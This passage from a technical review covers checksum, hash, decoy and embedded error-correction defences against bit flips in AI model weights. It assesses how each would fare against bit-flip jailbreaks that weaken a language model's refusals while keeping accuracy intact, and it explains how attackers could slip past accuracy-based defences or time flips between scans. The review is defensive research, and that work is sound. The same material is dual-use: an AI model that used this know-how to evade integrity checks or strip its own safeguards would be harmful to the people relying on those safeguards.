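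The software therefore reports an error only if the difference is larger than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 1 in the example above, it would report a change from 19 to 27 but miss a change from 19 to 19.5.

The classical tolerance is K × u, where K is the number of products in each sum and u is the relative rounding error of the format. It is valid only if K × u is at most 0.01. According to Khosla, with 4,096 products K × u is about 0.0005 in 32-bit floating point but about 32 in bfloat16, so the formula gives no usable tolerance for bfloat16.

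Gao and colleagues calculate a tolerance from the average, largest and smallest values in each row of the two matrices. It caused no false alarms in their tests, but in bfloat16 it was 48 to 158 times the actual rounding error, compared with 300 to 4,233 times for an older method, A-ABFT. When they flipped single bits, Gao's tolerance caught every flip in the top four exponent bits, but at most 20% of flips in the lowest exponent bit.

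A check can be about 1,000 times more sensitive if it compares the sums before the GPU rounds the result to 16 bits, according to Gao and colleagues. This requires changing the multiplication program, because a separate program can read only the rounded result. They also found that the tolerance depends on the format of the output, not the input. Multiplying FP8 numbers therefore needs no wider tolerance than multiplying FP16 numbers, as long as the GPU adds in 32 bits and writes the result in FP16.

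### A measured tolerance and what it misses

Khosla measured the rounding error instead of deriving a limit for it. Running 20,000 fault-free bfloat16 multiplications of random 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on a Tesla T4 gave about 80 million row comparisons. Khosla used the largest differences to estimate a tolerance that correct arithmetic would exceed in one multiplication per million.

That rate would be low enough for a language model. If each row belongs to one token, and the model has 32 layers with seven weight matrices each, it would give about one false alarm every 18 million tokens. However, Khosla warns that the tolerance applies only to the hardware it was measured on, and real activations are not random numbers.

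Khosla then flipped bits in the results of correct multiplications.

| Flipped bit | Single flips detected |
|---|---|
| Sign | 156 of 200 |
| Upper four exponent bits | 166 of 200 |
| Lower four exponent bits | 138 of 200 |
| Upper four mantissa bits | 10 of 200 |
| Lower three mantissa bits | 0 of 200 |

*Detection of single bit flips in bfloat16 results at the measured tolerance (Khosla).*

The check caught 76% of the exponent flips, below the 90% target Khosla set before collecting data. Flipping two or four of the lowest mantissa bits instead of one did not improve detection, as the check missed all 600 such samples. It also missed most flips in the upper mantissa bits, which changed a number by 3% to 49% in a separate test, so a fault can change one output substantially and still pass.

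The detection rate for sign flips stayed between 73% and 81% as the sums grew from 512 to 8,192 products, although Khosla had expected errors to be harder to find in longer sums. Khosla also found a bug in the analysis code that other developers could easily repeat. Some exponent flips produced infinity or "not a number", and the code did not count these results as detections. In the worst case, this lowered the measured detection rate by 14 percentage points. A checksum program has to raise an alarm when it gets either result.

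Tests on faulty hardware were even less encouraging. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) describes a trial of a 32-bit checksum on servers known to make errors. The checksum flagged errors often on only one server, and rarely or never on the others. The errors it missed may have been too small to exceed the tolerance, or may have happened outside the matrix multiplications it covered.

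### Tests on language models

Checksums were designed to find wrong numbers, whether or not they affect the model's answers. In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that a language model can tolerate, so that a chip doesn't waste time correcting them. In separate 2026 studies, Huang and colleagues and Altenbernd and colleagues looked for ways to reduce the overhead of these checks.

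| Study | Faults injected | Harm measured |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, March 2025 | Arithmetic: flips in the 32-bit results of INT8 multiplications | Worse text prediction and lower task accuracy |
| Huang and colleagues, June 2026 | Arithmetic and stored weights: flips in FP16 activations or weights | Lower task accuracy |
| Khosla, October 2026 | Arithmetic: 1, 2 or 4 flips in bfloat16 results | None |
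| Altenbernd and colleagues, October 2026 | Arithmetic: 1 to 256 flips in bfloat16 results | Any change in the generated text |

None of these studies measured whether a model still refused harmful requests.

#### Ignoring harmless errors

ReaLM is a design for an AI chip that runs at a low voltage to save energy. Low voltage causes arithmetic errors, and with an ordinary checksum the chip would have to repeat a multiplication after every error. Xie and colleagues assumed that error-correcting memory protected the weights, so they flipped bits only in the results.

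They found that the harm depended on where the errors occurred. Errors did the most harm in the last matrix of the attention step and the last matrix of the feed-forward step. Normalisation follows both, so one very large number distorts the average the model uses to rescale all the others. Elsewhere, the models tolerated a few large errors or many small ones, but not a moderate number of medium-sized ones.

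The chip therefore estimates the size of each error from the mismatch between the two sums. It ignores errors below one limit, counts the rest, and repeats the multiplication only if the count exceeds a second limit. Xie and colleagues set these limits so that perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rises by at most 0.3, or accuracy falls by at most 0.5%.

In one test, lowering the voltage from 0.9 to 0.72 volts for one type of attention matrix in OPT-1.3B raised perplexity by 18.54 without protection and by 0.29 with ReaLM. The chip used 23% less energy than with earlier methods, and the added circuits increased area by 1.42% and power by 1.79%. In a similar test on Llama 3 8B, ReaLM reduced the loss of accuracy from 7.64% to 0.47%. In the two sensitive places, it saved only about 2% to 3% of the energy.

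This approach has a security weakness because it defines harm by the effect on perplexity or accuracy. An error that barely affects either could still affect refusals, and the chip would ignore it by design.

#### Protecting only the sensitive layers

Huang and colleagues point out that checksums add memory traffic and that developers would have to rewrite many GPU programs to use them everywhere. They therefore protected only the matrices whose output is no wider than their input. In Phi-3.5-mini, these are the last matrices of the attention and feed-forward steps, the two places Xie and colleagues found most sensitive.

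Huang and colleagues suggest that squeezing many numbers into fewer concentrates the errors, while Xie and colleagues attribute the sensitivity to the normalisation that follows. The last feed-forward matrix outputs fewer numbers than it takes in and is followed by normalisation, so its sensitivity alone cannot show which explanation is right.

Across three models and four tasks, selective protection avoided 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss that the injected faults would have caused, while covering only 31% to 32% of the multiplication work, measured by number of operations. Huang and colleagues did not report how much the checks slowed the models.

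The paper does not specify whether the faults in this test were in activations or stored weights. The check it describes computes both totals from the weights in memory, so the result is evidence only about arithmetic errors.

#### A cheaper check than a checksum

Altenbernd and colleagues tested a check that needs no sums of the results. It uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits how large the result of multiplying a row by a column can be:

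|row × column| ≤ length of row × length of column

The length of a row or column is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. In the example, the longest row of W is (3, 4), with a length of √(9 + 16) = 5, and the longest column of X is (6, 8), with a length of 10, so no number in the product can exceed 5 × 10 = 50. The software compares every result with this one limit, which is quicker than calculating and comparing checksums.

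The limit is loose, so it misses some errors that the checksum catches. Changing 19 to 27, for example, would pass because 27 is below 50. Altenbernd and colleagues compared this limit, which they call the norm bound, with Gao and colleagues' checksum by flipping bits in four language models with 7 to 8 billion weights. On average, the norm bound still kept 99% of the checksum's ability to detect faults, and it reduced the overhead of the check by 87%. Neither method caused a false alarm.

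The norm bound's 99% is relative to the checksum, not to the total number of faults. Both methods caught mainly flips in exponent bits and missed some mantissa flips that changed the generated text. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest that the checksum's tolerance may also be loose in these layers, which would explain why the simpler check did as well.

The norm bound did much worse on Mixtral-8x7B, where it kept only 55% of the checksum's ability to detect faults. Mixtral sends each token to a few of its "experts", or groups of feed-forward weights. A small matrix called the router determines which experts are used, and a slight error can change the selection.

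A missed error can also corrupt the intermediate values that the model stores during a conversation and reuses for every later token. Neither check examines these stored values again, so the error can keep affecting the answer until the conversation ends. When Altenbernd and colleagues made the models recalculate the values each time, fewer faults changed the text.

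## Does a checksum still work when the weights were changed on purpose?

A checksum still works if it was calculated before the attack and stored where the attacker can't alter it. An exact sum then reveals any single changed weight. Several changes can cancel out in a plain sum, but they rarely do if the software first multiplies the weights by secret random values. In tests on image and speech classifiers, stored checksums caught nearly every attack that used deliberately chosen bit flips, but those tests measured accuracy and didn't check whether a language model still refuses harmful requests.

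### Before or after the flip

In the previous section's example, W has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and X has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). If a bit flip turns the 3 in W into 11 before the multiplication, the product has the rows (19, 22) and (83, 98), so its column sums are 102 and 120 instead of 62 and 72.

If the software adds up the weights after the flip, it gets column sums of 12 and 6. Multiplying these by X gives 12 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 102 and 12 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 120. Both totals match the product because the software multiplied correctly, using the wrong weight, so it reports no error.

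A reference checksum is computed from the weights while they are known to be correct, then stored separately from them. Here, it is the original column sums, 4 and 6.

| Column sums of W | Expected sums of the product | Actual sums | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken after the flip: 12, 6 | 102, 120 | 102, 120 | No error reported |
| Reference: 4, 6 | 62, 72 | 102, 120 | Error reported |

Comparing row sums instead doesn't help. That check adds up the activations and multiplies the sum by the weights in memory, so the changed weight affects both totals equally. In the second row, both come to 181.

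Many ABFT designs compute their checksums too late to catch a flip in memory. Khosla, for example, recalculated the checksum from the two matrices at every multiplication, so it would include any weight that had already flipped. Kosaian and Rashmi describe computing the weight sums in advance, but only to save time, and they relied on error-correcting memory to handle memory faults.

### Where to keep the reference

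Li, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Soft-Error Detection for Low-precision Deep Learning Recommendation Models*, used precomputed sums to catch memory errors in INT8 models that recommend content. Weights stay in memory much longer than activations, so they are more likely to be corrupted by an error.

The software keeps each sum within eight bits by storing only its remainder after division by 127. A single flip changes an INT8 weight by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 127, so the remainder of the weights' sum always changes. But the software compares results computed after the weights have been multiplied by activations, so the change is multiplied too. If the activation is 0, 127 or 254, the remainder stays the same. This is harmless at 0, because the weight has no effect on the result, but at 127 or 254 the software misses a real error.

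Li, Huang and colleagues expected their check to catch at least 98.8% of single bit flips in the weights when the activations were random, but it caught 2,663 of 2,800, or 95.1%. It also caught all 2,800 flips in the 32-bit results and raised no false alarms in 2,800 error-free runs. It slowed the multiplication by less than 20% for all 28 matrix shapes tested, and by less than 10% for 17 of them.

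The software stores these sums in the same blocks of ordinary memory as the weights. Because the sums take up so little space, the researchers assumed they contain no errors. That assumption is reasonable for random flips but much weaker against an attacker, who may be able to flip bits in the sums as well as in the weights.

Reference checksums are small enough to store separately from the weights. With one four-byte sum for every 4,096 weights, an INT8 model with 7 billion weights needs about 7 MB of checksums, or 0.1% of the model's size. They have to be stored in memory that resists bit flips, which rules out another region of the same DRAM.

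### What a plain sum can miss

An exact comparison of a column's checksum with its reference value always reveals a single changed weight, but multiple changes in the same column can cancel out, just as errors in a result can.

Every fixed sum of this kind misses some combinations of changes. Adding more sums, each with different multipliers, catches more faults, as Kosaian and Rashmi note, but some combinations still go undetected as long as there are fewer sums than weights in the column. An attacker who knows the multipliers could look for such a combination, but it would also have to weaken the model's refusals.

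### Secret multipliers

The remedy is for the defender to pick a random multiplier for each row of W and keep it secret. The software multiplies each row by its multiplier before adding up the columns, and does the same with the rows of the product. The method comes from Freivalds, who showed in 1977 how to check a matrix product without repeating the multiplication.

Suppose the multipliers for the two rows are 3 and 5. The reference sums are then 3 × 1 + 5 × 3 = 18 and 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26, so the expected total for the first column of the product is 18 × 5 + 26 × 7 = 272. The correct product gives 3 × 19 + 5 × 43 = 272. The product with the flipped weight gives 3 × 19 + 5 × 83 = 472.

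Changes that cancel in a plain sum do not cancel here. If the 3 in W rises by 8 and the 1 above it falls by 8, the reference sum is off by 5 × 8 − 3 × 8 = 16.

Freivalds used multipliers of 0 and 1 and proved that a wrong product passes one check with a probability of at most 1/2. After k checks with fresh multipliers, the probability is at most

(1/2)ᵏ

so 20 checks leave less than one chance in a million. A larger range of multipliers works faster. If each multiplier is equally likely to be any of S values, a wrong product passes a single check with a probability of at most 1/S.

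To see why, suppose one number in the product is wrong, and fix the multipliers of all the other rows. At most one of the S possible values of the remaining multiplier makes the errors cancel. The attacker therefore has at most a one in S chance of escaping detection, whichever weights they changed, provided they chose the changes without knowing the multipliers. This guarantee is much stronger than a high detection rate for random errors, because it makes no assumption about which bits flip.

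Tramèr and Boneh applied the method to neural networks in *Slalom* (2019). They ran image classifiers in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor isolated from all other software. Matrix multiplication is slow there, so they handed it to an untrusted GPU and checked the results. Because the weights stay the same, the protected environment could combine them with the secret multipliers once, in advance. This arrangement processed 6 to 20 times as many images per second as running the whole network in the protected environment. It was also designed for a GPU that might return any false result, a stronger opponent than an attacker who flips a few bits.

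For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the check takes 8,192 multiplications per token, about 0.05% of the number in the matrix multiplication itself.

The guarantee depends on keeping the multipliers secret and doing the arithmetic exactly. After the GPUBreach attack, an ordinary program could read all of an A6000's memory, so multipliers stored there would not have stayed secret. Slalom converted its numbers to whole numbers to keep the arithmetic exact. The sums must also either be wide enough never to overflow or be taken modulo a prime, because otherwise several values of a multiplier can make the errors cancel.

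Models with quantised weights often multiply in floating point, so a check on the results has to allow for rounding error and can miss changes within that tolerance. The weights themselves are stored as integers, so software can instead check them exactly in memory.

### Three checks on stored weights

Three defences published between 2021 and 2023 check the stored weights directly. They are meant to stop attacks that ruin a classifier by flipping a few chosen bits, and were tested on models with 8-bit weights.

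| Defence | What it checks | Where the reference is | Detected | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | Groups covering all weights | On-chip memory | About 96% of flips (ResNet-18) | 1.8% to 5.3% |
| HASHTAG | 1 to 5 layers | On-chip memory | All attacks | Under 1% |
| NeuroPots | Weights of decoy neurons | Trusted execution environment | All attacks | 1.1% to 9.7% |

*Results reported for each defence. The RADAR figure counts individual flips, while the other two count attacks in which the defence found at least one flip.*

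#### RADAR

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, divided the weights into groups and stored a two-bit signature for each, taken from the sum of the group's weights. The software recalculates the signature whenever it loads the weights from memory. They chose these two bits because the attack they studied flipped the top bit of a weight in all 1,000 cases on one classifier and in 913 of 1,000 on another.

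A secret 16-bit key determines whether each weight is added or subtracted, which is like using secret multipliers of 1 and −1. Each group also takes its weights from scattered places in the layer, so two flips are less likely to fall in the same group.

With 512 weights per group, the signatures for ResNet-18 took up 5.6 KB, and the check found an average of 9.6 out of 10 flips. Detecting one flip is enough to raise an alarm. In a separate simulation with groups of 32 weights, all ten flips went undetected only about once in 100,000 trials. A standard 13-bit error-detecting code would have needed 36.4 KB and about five times as much extra time.

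Li, Rakin and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the checksum but not its key or how the weights are grouped. When this attacker added ten more flips to offset the first ten in the checksum, detection fell sharply without the scattered grouping but stayed about the same with it. An attacker who avoided the top bit needed about 30 flips instead of 10 to do similar damage, and the researchers proposed a third signature bit to catch such flips.

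After an alarm, RADAR sets every weight in the affected group to zero. Ten flips had cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.2%. Zeroing restored it to 60.7% with groups of 512 weights, or 66.3% with groups of 128. The paper's abstract reports more than 69%, which its table does not support. *Crossfire* (2025), a defence for networks that process graphs, points out that zeroing also removes undamaged weights, which does further harm when there are many flips.

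#### HASHTAG

*HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) replaced the sum with a hash, a short code calculated from all the weights in a layer. The calculation uses a table of the numbers from 0 to 255 in random order. For each weight, the software combines the current code with the weight's eight bits and looks up the result in the table to get the next code.

No number occurs twice in the table, so changing one weight always changes the next code, and this difference carries through to the end. The hash therefore always catches a single changed weight. If two or more weights in a layer change, there is a 1/256 chance that the codes will match again and the hash will miss the change. The software reads the weights in a secret order, so an attacker can't calculate in advance which changes would pass. Running the calculation more than once gives a longer hash and a smaller chance of a miss.

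HASHTAG checks only the layers where changing a weight is likely to reduce accuracy the most. Javaheripi and Koushanfar attacked six image classifiers 50 times each. Detecting every attack required checking one or two layers in four of the classifiers, three in ResNet-34 and five in MobileNetV2. The hashes and their tables needed at most 1.3 KB. The researchers assumed that the attacker knows which layers are checked, but the attack they tested was not designed to avoid those layers.

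#### NeuroPots

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *NeuroPots*, argued that nobody can predict where an attack will flip bits. They attacked ResNet-20 three times with different sample images, and no layer was hit in all three runs, which shows that the choice of flips depends on the attacker's data. This doesn't contradict HASHTAG's result on the same type of network, because checking two layers can catch every attack even if neither layer is hit every time.

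Their solution was to plant decoys. In one version, they double the output of a few neurons and halve the weights that receive it. The network's results stay the same, but a flip in one of those weights now does twice as much damage, which attracts an attacker looking for the most damaging bits. The software then needs to check only the decoys' weights, by comparing their sums with the original sums.

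This caught every attack on five image classifiers and a speech recogniser, including four kinds designed to avoid decoys when the attacker didn't know where they were. The decoys lowered accuracy by up to about two percentage points. After an alarm, the software replaced the decoys' weights with clean copies, which brought accuracy to within three points of the original in 85% to 90% of ordinary attacks and 75% to 82% of the attacks designed to avoid decoys.

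An attacker who knows exactly where the decoys are can bypass them. Liu, Yin and colleagues responded by making the remaining neurons less sensitive and adding more decoys. On ResNet-20, this raised the number of flips such an attacker needed from 14 to as many as 243. *Crossfire* points out that NeuroPots doesn't detect changes outside the decoys, so it cannot confirm that the model is back to its original state after a repair.

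*Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025) later found that training a model to be less sensitive to flips reduced the number of decoys needed by 60% to 80%, another result about accuracy.

### Accuracy is a poor measure of a jailbreak

HASHTAG and NeuroPots rely on the attacker targeting the weights that matter most to accuracy. An attacker who wants a jailbreak looks for flips that weaken refusals but leave accuracy mostly intact. A layer that ranks low for accuracy could still matter for refusals, and an attacker trying to preserve ordinary answers may avoid a decoy that magnifies damage to them.

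The same problem affects tolerant ABFT designs such as ReaLM, which lets accuracy fall by up to 0.5%. The flips in Coalson and colleagues' jailbreaks lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on average, but general-knowledge scores fell by only 0.8, and Llama 3 8B's rose by half a point. A designer who set the tolerance with a knowledge test could therefore conclude that these flips were harmless.

Xie and colleagues also set ReaLM's limits from tests with random errors. An error chosen by an attacker can match a tolerated random error in size and frequency but have a very different effect. Changing one weight alters only one number per token in the result of a multiplication, and ReaLM ignores a few such errors in most parts of the model.

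Huang and colleagues justify checking only some matrices partly on the grounds that later layers can correct many errors on their own. But later layers, by definition, don't correct flips that an attacker selected because they change the final answer.

None of these ABFT studies measured refusals. Adding a set of harmful requests to their tests would be a simple improvement, but it would still show only the effect of random errors.

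For stored weights, an exact comparison with a reference checksum is better than a tolerant check, because the weights of a running model should never change. The comparison has no rounding to allow for, and nobody has to decide in advance which weights matter for refusals. An operator could use it alongside a tolerant check on the arithmetic.

### Is it too slow to check everything?

Coalson and colleagues object that defences which detect changed weights either check the whole model, with high overhead, or, like NeuroPots, check only the weights critical to classification. Their experiments on language models tested other types of defence with lower overhead, so they did not measure the overhead of a full check or how many of their bit flips a partial check would catch.

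NeuroPots and HASHTAG choose which parts of a network to check by how much they affect accuracy, and their results don't show that this selection would catch a jailbreak. Monitoring a fixed random selection isn't a good alternative. On ResNet-20, Liu, Yin and colleagues had to monitor at least half the neurons to detect more than 90% of attacks, which made the network take 2.6 times as long to run.

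The first half is weaker, because a language model reads all its weights for every token anyway. A check built into the multiplication program could use each weight as it arrives, with little extra memory traffic. Liu and Chen note that the overhead of such checks depends strongly on the hardware and how the program accesses memory. Developers would also have to rewrite the multiplication programs.

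A separate scan would be simpler. An A6000 can read an 8 GB model in about 10 milliseconds, so if it can add up the weights as fast as it reads them, a full scan every second would take about 1% of the GPU's time. A jailbroken model could then answer requests for up to a second before the alarm. Li, Rakin and colleagues warn that an attacker can time an attack to fall between periodic checks. But the flips persist, so the next scan would still find them unless the attacker had restored the bits first.

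For the same reason, the software doesn't have to check everything at once. If it checked a different 1% of the weights with each token, it would cover the whole model in 100 tokens, fewer than many answers contain. The attacker would gain nothing from knowing which weights mattered most to accuracy, because the software would check every weight.

A full scan can also cover the parts of a quantised model that are not codes, such as scales and normalisation weights. Liu and Chen point out that protecting the most critical weight bits leaves the scales exposed, and matrix checksums don't usually cover normalisation weights. A scan can treat every stored byte as a whole number, so it can check both in the same way as the codes. The scales and normalisation weights are small enough to check with every token.

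## Can error correction be built into the quantised weights themselves?

Error correction can be built into the weights themselves, at least in INT8 models. Some bits of an INT8 weight matter so little that software can overwrite them with check bits, which gives the model an error-correcting code without using more memory. Unlike a checksum, this code can restore the original weight. In tests on INT8 language models, a 2026 scheme called SANAI completely undid two published attacks when the flips hit the layers it protected. However, it leaves a large part of the model unprotected, and INT4 weights have too few spare bits for it. The tests measured accuracy and text prediction, not refusals.

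### Spare bits in small weights

INT8 codes run from −128 to 127, but few weights need the whole range. Guan, Ning and colleagues (2019), in *In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN*, found that more than 99% of the weights in nine image classifiers had codes with absolute values below 64. In such codes, the second bit from the left always repeats the sign bit (5 is 00000101 and −5 is 11111011), so software can store a check bit there instead. After using the check bit, the memory hardware copies the sign bit back into that position.

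Eight weights take up 64 bits. If seven of them are small, they have room for one check bit each, which leaves 57 data bits. By Hamming's condition, correcting one error in these takes six check bits (2⁶ = 57 + 6 + 1), and the seventh is the overall check that makes the code SECDED. The model gets the same guarantee as in server memory, without the extra 12.5% of storage that server memory uses for check bits.

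But large weights can occur anywhere, and two in the same block would leave too little room for the error-correction bits. Guan and colleagues therefore retrained the classifiers so that almost all the large weights fell in every eighth position, and clipped the few exceptions. One small classifier's accuracy dropped from 57.0% to 11.5% when they first clipped its weights, but returned to 57.1% after about four passes through the training data.

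The code was tested only on random flips. With one bit in 1,000 flipped, ResNet-18 lost 73 percentage points of accuracy without protection, 3.0 with the built-in code and 2.8 with ordinary SECDED. Against three chosen flips in one block, the built-in code is as weak as ordinary SECDED. To use it on a language model, an operator would have to retrain the model and check that retraining had not weakened its refusals.

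### Later embedded codes

Other schemes store check bits in the lowest bits of a weight. *ESupNNet* (2026) describes Stegano-ECC, which calculates check bits for the bits that affect the model's output and stores them in less relevant bits. Weight nulling uses an embedded parity bit to detect an error, then replaces the damaged weight with a value that limits the distortion.

In *Value-aware Parity Insertion ECC for Fault-tolerant Deep Neural Network* (2022), Lee and Yang proposed an error-correcting code that is embedded in the weights and needs no retraining. On average, their models kept full accuracy at error rates 15.1 times as high as with Guan and colleagues' code, and 122.5 times as high as with weight nulling.

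E3-CODE followed in 2026. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on E3-CODE, describe it in *SANAI* as a code that treats every layer and bit position alike and has no secret key. In tests with bursts of errors affecting 6% of the bits, models kept 58% of their original accuracy with value-aware parity, 72% with E3-CODE, and 94% with a stronger version of E3-CODE.

Quantised models also contain 16-bit numbers, such as scales and normalisation weights, and researchers have proposed ways to build protection into 16-bit formats. *UniCASE* (2026) builds a code for the most critical bits into a new 16-bit format. In *Uncovering the Limits of ECCs in Vision Transformers* (2026), Ahmadilivani, Roots and colleagues copied the top exponent bit of each weight into its two lowest mantissa bits, so that a majority vote corrects a flip in any one of the three. On two small image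 models, this worked better than SECDED against random flips. An attacker would need to flip two bits in the same number instead of one, which is only a modest obstacle.

*Repair Brain Damage* (Li, Cho and colleagues, 2026) brings embedded codes closer to ABFT by making the weights satisfy fixed linear equations. This allows both memory and computation errors to be detected and corrected without adding parameters.

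### How SANAI protects a model

SANAI, which Rahaman and colleagues published in November 2026, concentrates its check bits on the layers where flips do the most damage. It finds these layers by flipping random bits in one layer at a time and measuring how much accuracy falls. For attacks on language models, it uses a faster estimate based on each weight's size and gradient (how strongly the model's error depends on that weight). It then selects the most sensitive layers until they contain a set share of the weights, usually 40% in the language-model tests.

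SANAI protects the top four bits of each weight in these layers. It leaves the lower four uncorrected because flipping one of them changes an INT8 weight by at most 8 steps in a range of 255.

The protection is a BCH code, a relative of Hamming's codes that can correct several errors. In a codeword of n bits, it repairs any t wrong bits, wherever they are, because any two codewords differ in at least 2t + 1 positions. Each additional correctable error costs about seven more check bits at the length that Rahaman and colleagues chose. They used two versions:

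| Version | Weights per codeword | Data bits | Check bits | Errors it can correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 24 | 96 | 32 | 4 |
| Strong | 12 | 48 | 88 | 12 |

*SANAI's two codes when they protect the top four bits of each weight.*

The software stores the check bits in the low-order bits of the less sensitive layers, called carriers, and disguises them with a secret key. In the simplest version, the key supplies a random-looking bit for each check bit, and the software inverts the check bit only if the key's bit is 1. Anyone with the key can reverse this, but to everyone else the stored bits look random. With 3% of the protected bits wrong, a ResNet-18 image classifier reached 94.7% accuracy after repair with the right key and 44.6% with a wrong one.

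The key also determines which weights share a codeword. The software shuffles each layer's protected weights into a secret order before dividing them into groups, so neighbouring weights usually end up in different codewords.

To repair the model, the software recovers the check bits with the key, decodes each codeword and writes the corrected top bits back.

Although this adds no memory, the check bits take up much of the carriers. With the strong code, each protected weight needs 4 × 88/48 ≈ 7.3 check bits, while a carrier weight holds up to five. If ρ is the protected share of the weights, the check bits fit only if

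7.3ρ ≤ 5(1 − ρ)

so ρ can be at most 41%. Rahaman and colleagues give a limit of 48%, which applies when the code protects three bits per weight instead of four. Above the limit, the software puts the remaining check bits in the low-order bits of the protected layers.

They also state that hiding the check bits moves a carrier weight by at most one step. This is true if each weight carries one check bit, but storing five arbitrary bits in an INT8 weight can move it by up to 16 steps. They nevertheless report the same perplexity for protected and unprotected language models when no bits have flipped.

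### Why scattering matters

The bits that do the most damage when flipped are often close together in a model. Rahaman and colleagues simulated an attack on ResNet-18 that flipped up to 500 chosen bits, and protected 10% of the weights with the light code. They compared codewords made of neighbouring weights with codewords made of scattered ones, using the same flips for both.

| Flips | Grouping | Codewords with more than 4 errors | Most errors in one codeword | Accuracy after repair |
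|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Neighbours | 3 | 12 | 66.0% |
| 100 | Scattered | 0 | 2 | 95.1% |
| 500 | Neighbours | 22 | 14 | 10.1% |
| 500 | Scattered | 0 | 3 | 94.9% |

*Effect of scattering on the same flips in ResNet-18, which had to sort images into ten classes (Rahaman and colleagues).*

The attack overloaded 22 codewords when each codeword protected neighbouring weights, and accuracy fell to the level of guessing. When the weights in each codeword were scattered instead, the attack overloaded none, and accuracy stayed within a fraction of a point of the original.

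Five flips are enough to overload a codeword of the light code if the attacker can aim them all at it. If the layer has 1,000 codewords and the attacker doesn't know the secret order, the flips land in codewords roughly at random. Rahaman and colleagues estimate that it would then take around 400 flips before any codeword failed.

They repeated the 500-flip attack with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on three image collections. Scattering left no overloaded codewords in five of the six cases and reduced them from nine to five in the sixth. But it could not help with flips outside the protected layers. In one case, the code repaired every codeword, but accuracy was still only 1.5% because the attack had also flipped bits among the other 90% of the weights.

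### How many errors a codeword can take

When an attacker doesn't know the secret order, the flips in a layer behave much like random ones, so probability theory can predict how often a codeword fails. Suppose that each of n exposed bits flips independently with probability p. The code fails if more than t of them are wrong:

P(failure) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from t + 1 to n

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of n. Rahaman and colleagues assume that errors do not reach the carriers, so with the strong code only the 48 data bits are exposed, and t is 12.

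| Bit-error rate | Chance that a codeword fails |
|---|---|
| 3% | about 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 6% | about 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 12% | about 0.003 |
| 20% | about 0.15 |

*Values of the formula for n = 48 and t = 12.*

The paper gives 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ for a 3% error rate. That must be a mistake, because it is higher than the paper's value for 6%, and more errors cannot make failure less likely. The formula gives a similar value if about 127 bits are exposed, so the calculation may have counted the check bits as well.

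Even a small chance of failure per codeword leads to many failures in a large model. If the strong code protected 40% of a model with 7 billion weights, it would use about 230 million codewords, and around 800 of them would fail at a 6% error rate.

In the burst-error tests that E3-CODE's developers designed, SANAI kept 97% of the models' original accuracy at a 6% error rate, compared with 94% for the stronger version of E3-CODE. The results are not fully comparable, because Rahaman and colleagues took the other schemes' figures from the E3-CODE paper, which used different versions of the models. It is also unclear whether the earlier schemes had the advantage of error-free carriers.

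These error rates are far higher than in any known bit-flip jailbreak. Flipping 150 bits in an INT8 model with 8 billion weights changes about two bits in a billion. Even on an A6000 under the GPUThor attack, only about one bit in 75,000 flipped. Surviving a 12% error rate therefore does little to show whether SANAI would stop a jailbreak. An attacker has to put at least 13 errors into the same 12 weights to defeat the strong code, which is very unlikely with a few dozen flips and a secret order.

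### Two attacks on language models

Rahaman and colleagues tested SANAI against AttentionBreaker, a 2024 attack that makes language models produce gibberish, and against SilentStriker, which keeps the text fluent but makes the answers worse. *SilentStriker* reports that AttentionBreaker needed only three flips to cut Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 67% to 0%. SilentStriker used 50 flips to cut the score of an INT8 version of Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems from 65.7% to 7.6%. An AI judge's rating of how natural the text sounded fell only from 66.0 to 61.1 out of 100, so an operator who checked only for fluency could easily miss the attack.

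Rahaman and colleagues recreated both attacks on their own INT8 models and protected the models with the strong code. SANAI covered 40% of the weights against AttentionBreaker and 60% against SilentStriker.

| Model | Attack | Flips | MMLU after attack | MMLU after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 0.5B | AttentionBreaker | 26 | 23.8% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AttentionBreaker | 500 | 25.0% | 79.2% |
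| Llama 3 8B | AttentionBreaker | 10 | 27.0% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | AttentionBreaker, adapted to SANAI | 1,174,405 | 23.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | SilentStriker | 160 | 43.0% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SilentStriker | 160 | 22.0% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SilentStriker | 160 | 76.0% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | SilentStriker | 160 | 37.0% | 70.0% |

*Scores on a four-option test, where guessing gives 25%. Every score after repair equals the original score (Rahaman and colleagues).*

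The recreated AttentionBreaker was weaker than the original with very few flips. Three flips reduced Llama 3 8B's score from 71.0% to 63.8%, rather than to zero. Ten flips did severe damage, however, and SANAI repaired it completely.

SANAI could undo more than a million flips because AttentionBreaker flips only sign bits. Each weight has one sign bit and each codeword covers 12 weights, so the attack can cause at most 12 errors per codeword, which is the most the strong code can correct. The code can therefore correct any number of sign-bit flips in the protected layers, even if the attacker knows the key, provided the check bits are intact.

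The repaired weights were identical to the originals, bit for bit. A model with its original weights also has its original refusals, so the repair would undo a jailbreak if every flip fell within the protected bits and no codeword had more than 12 errors, even though nobody designed the code with refusals in mind.

The code also raised no false alarms on 11.9 million undamaged codewords. Rahaman and colleagues then flipped between 1 and 100 random sign bits in the protected layers of Qwen2 0.5B. SANAI detected and repaired every attack in 20 trials at each of seven flip counts.

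### When the attacker knows the code

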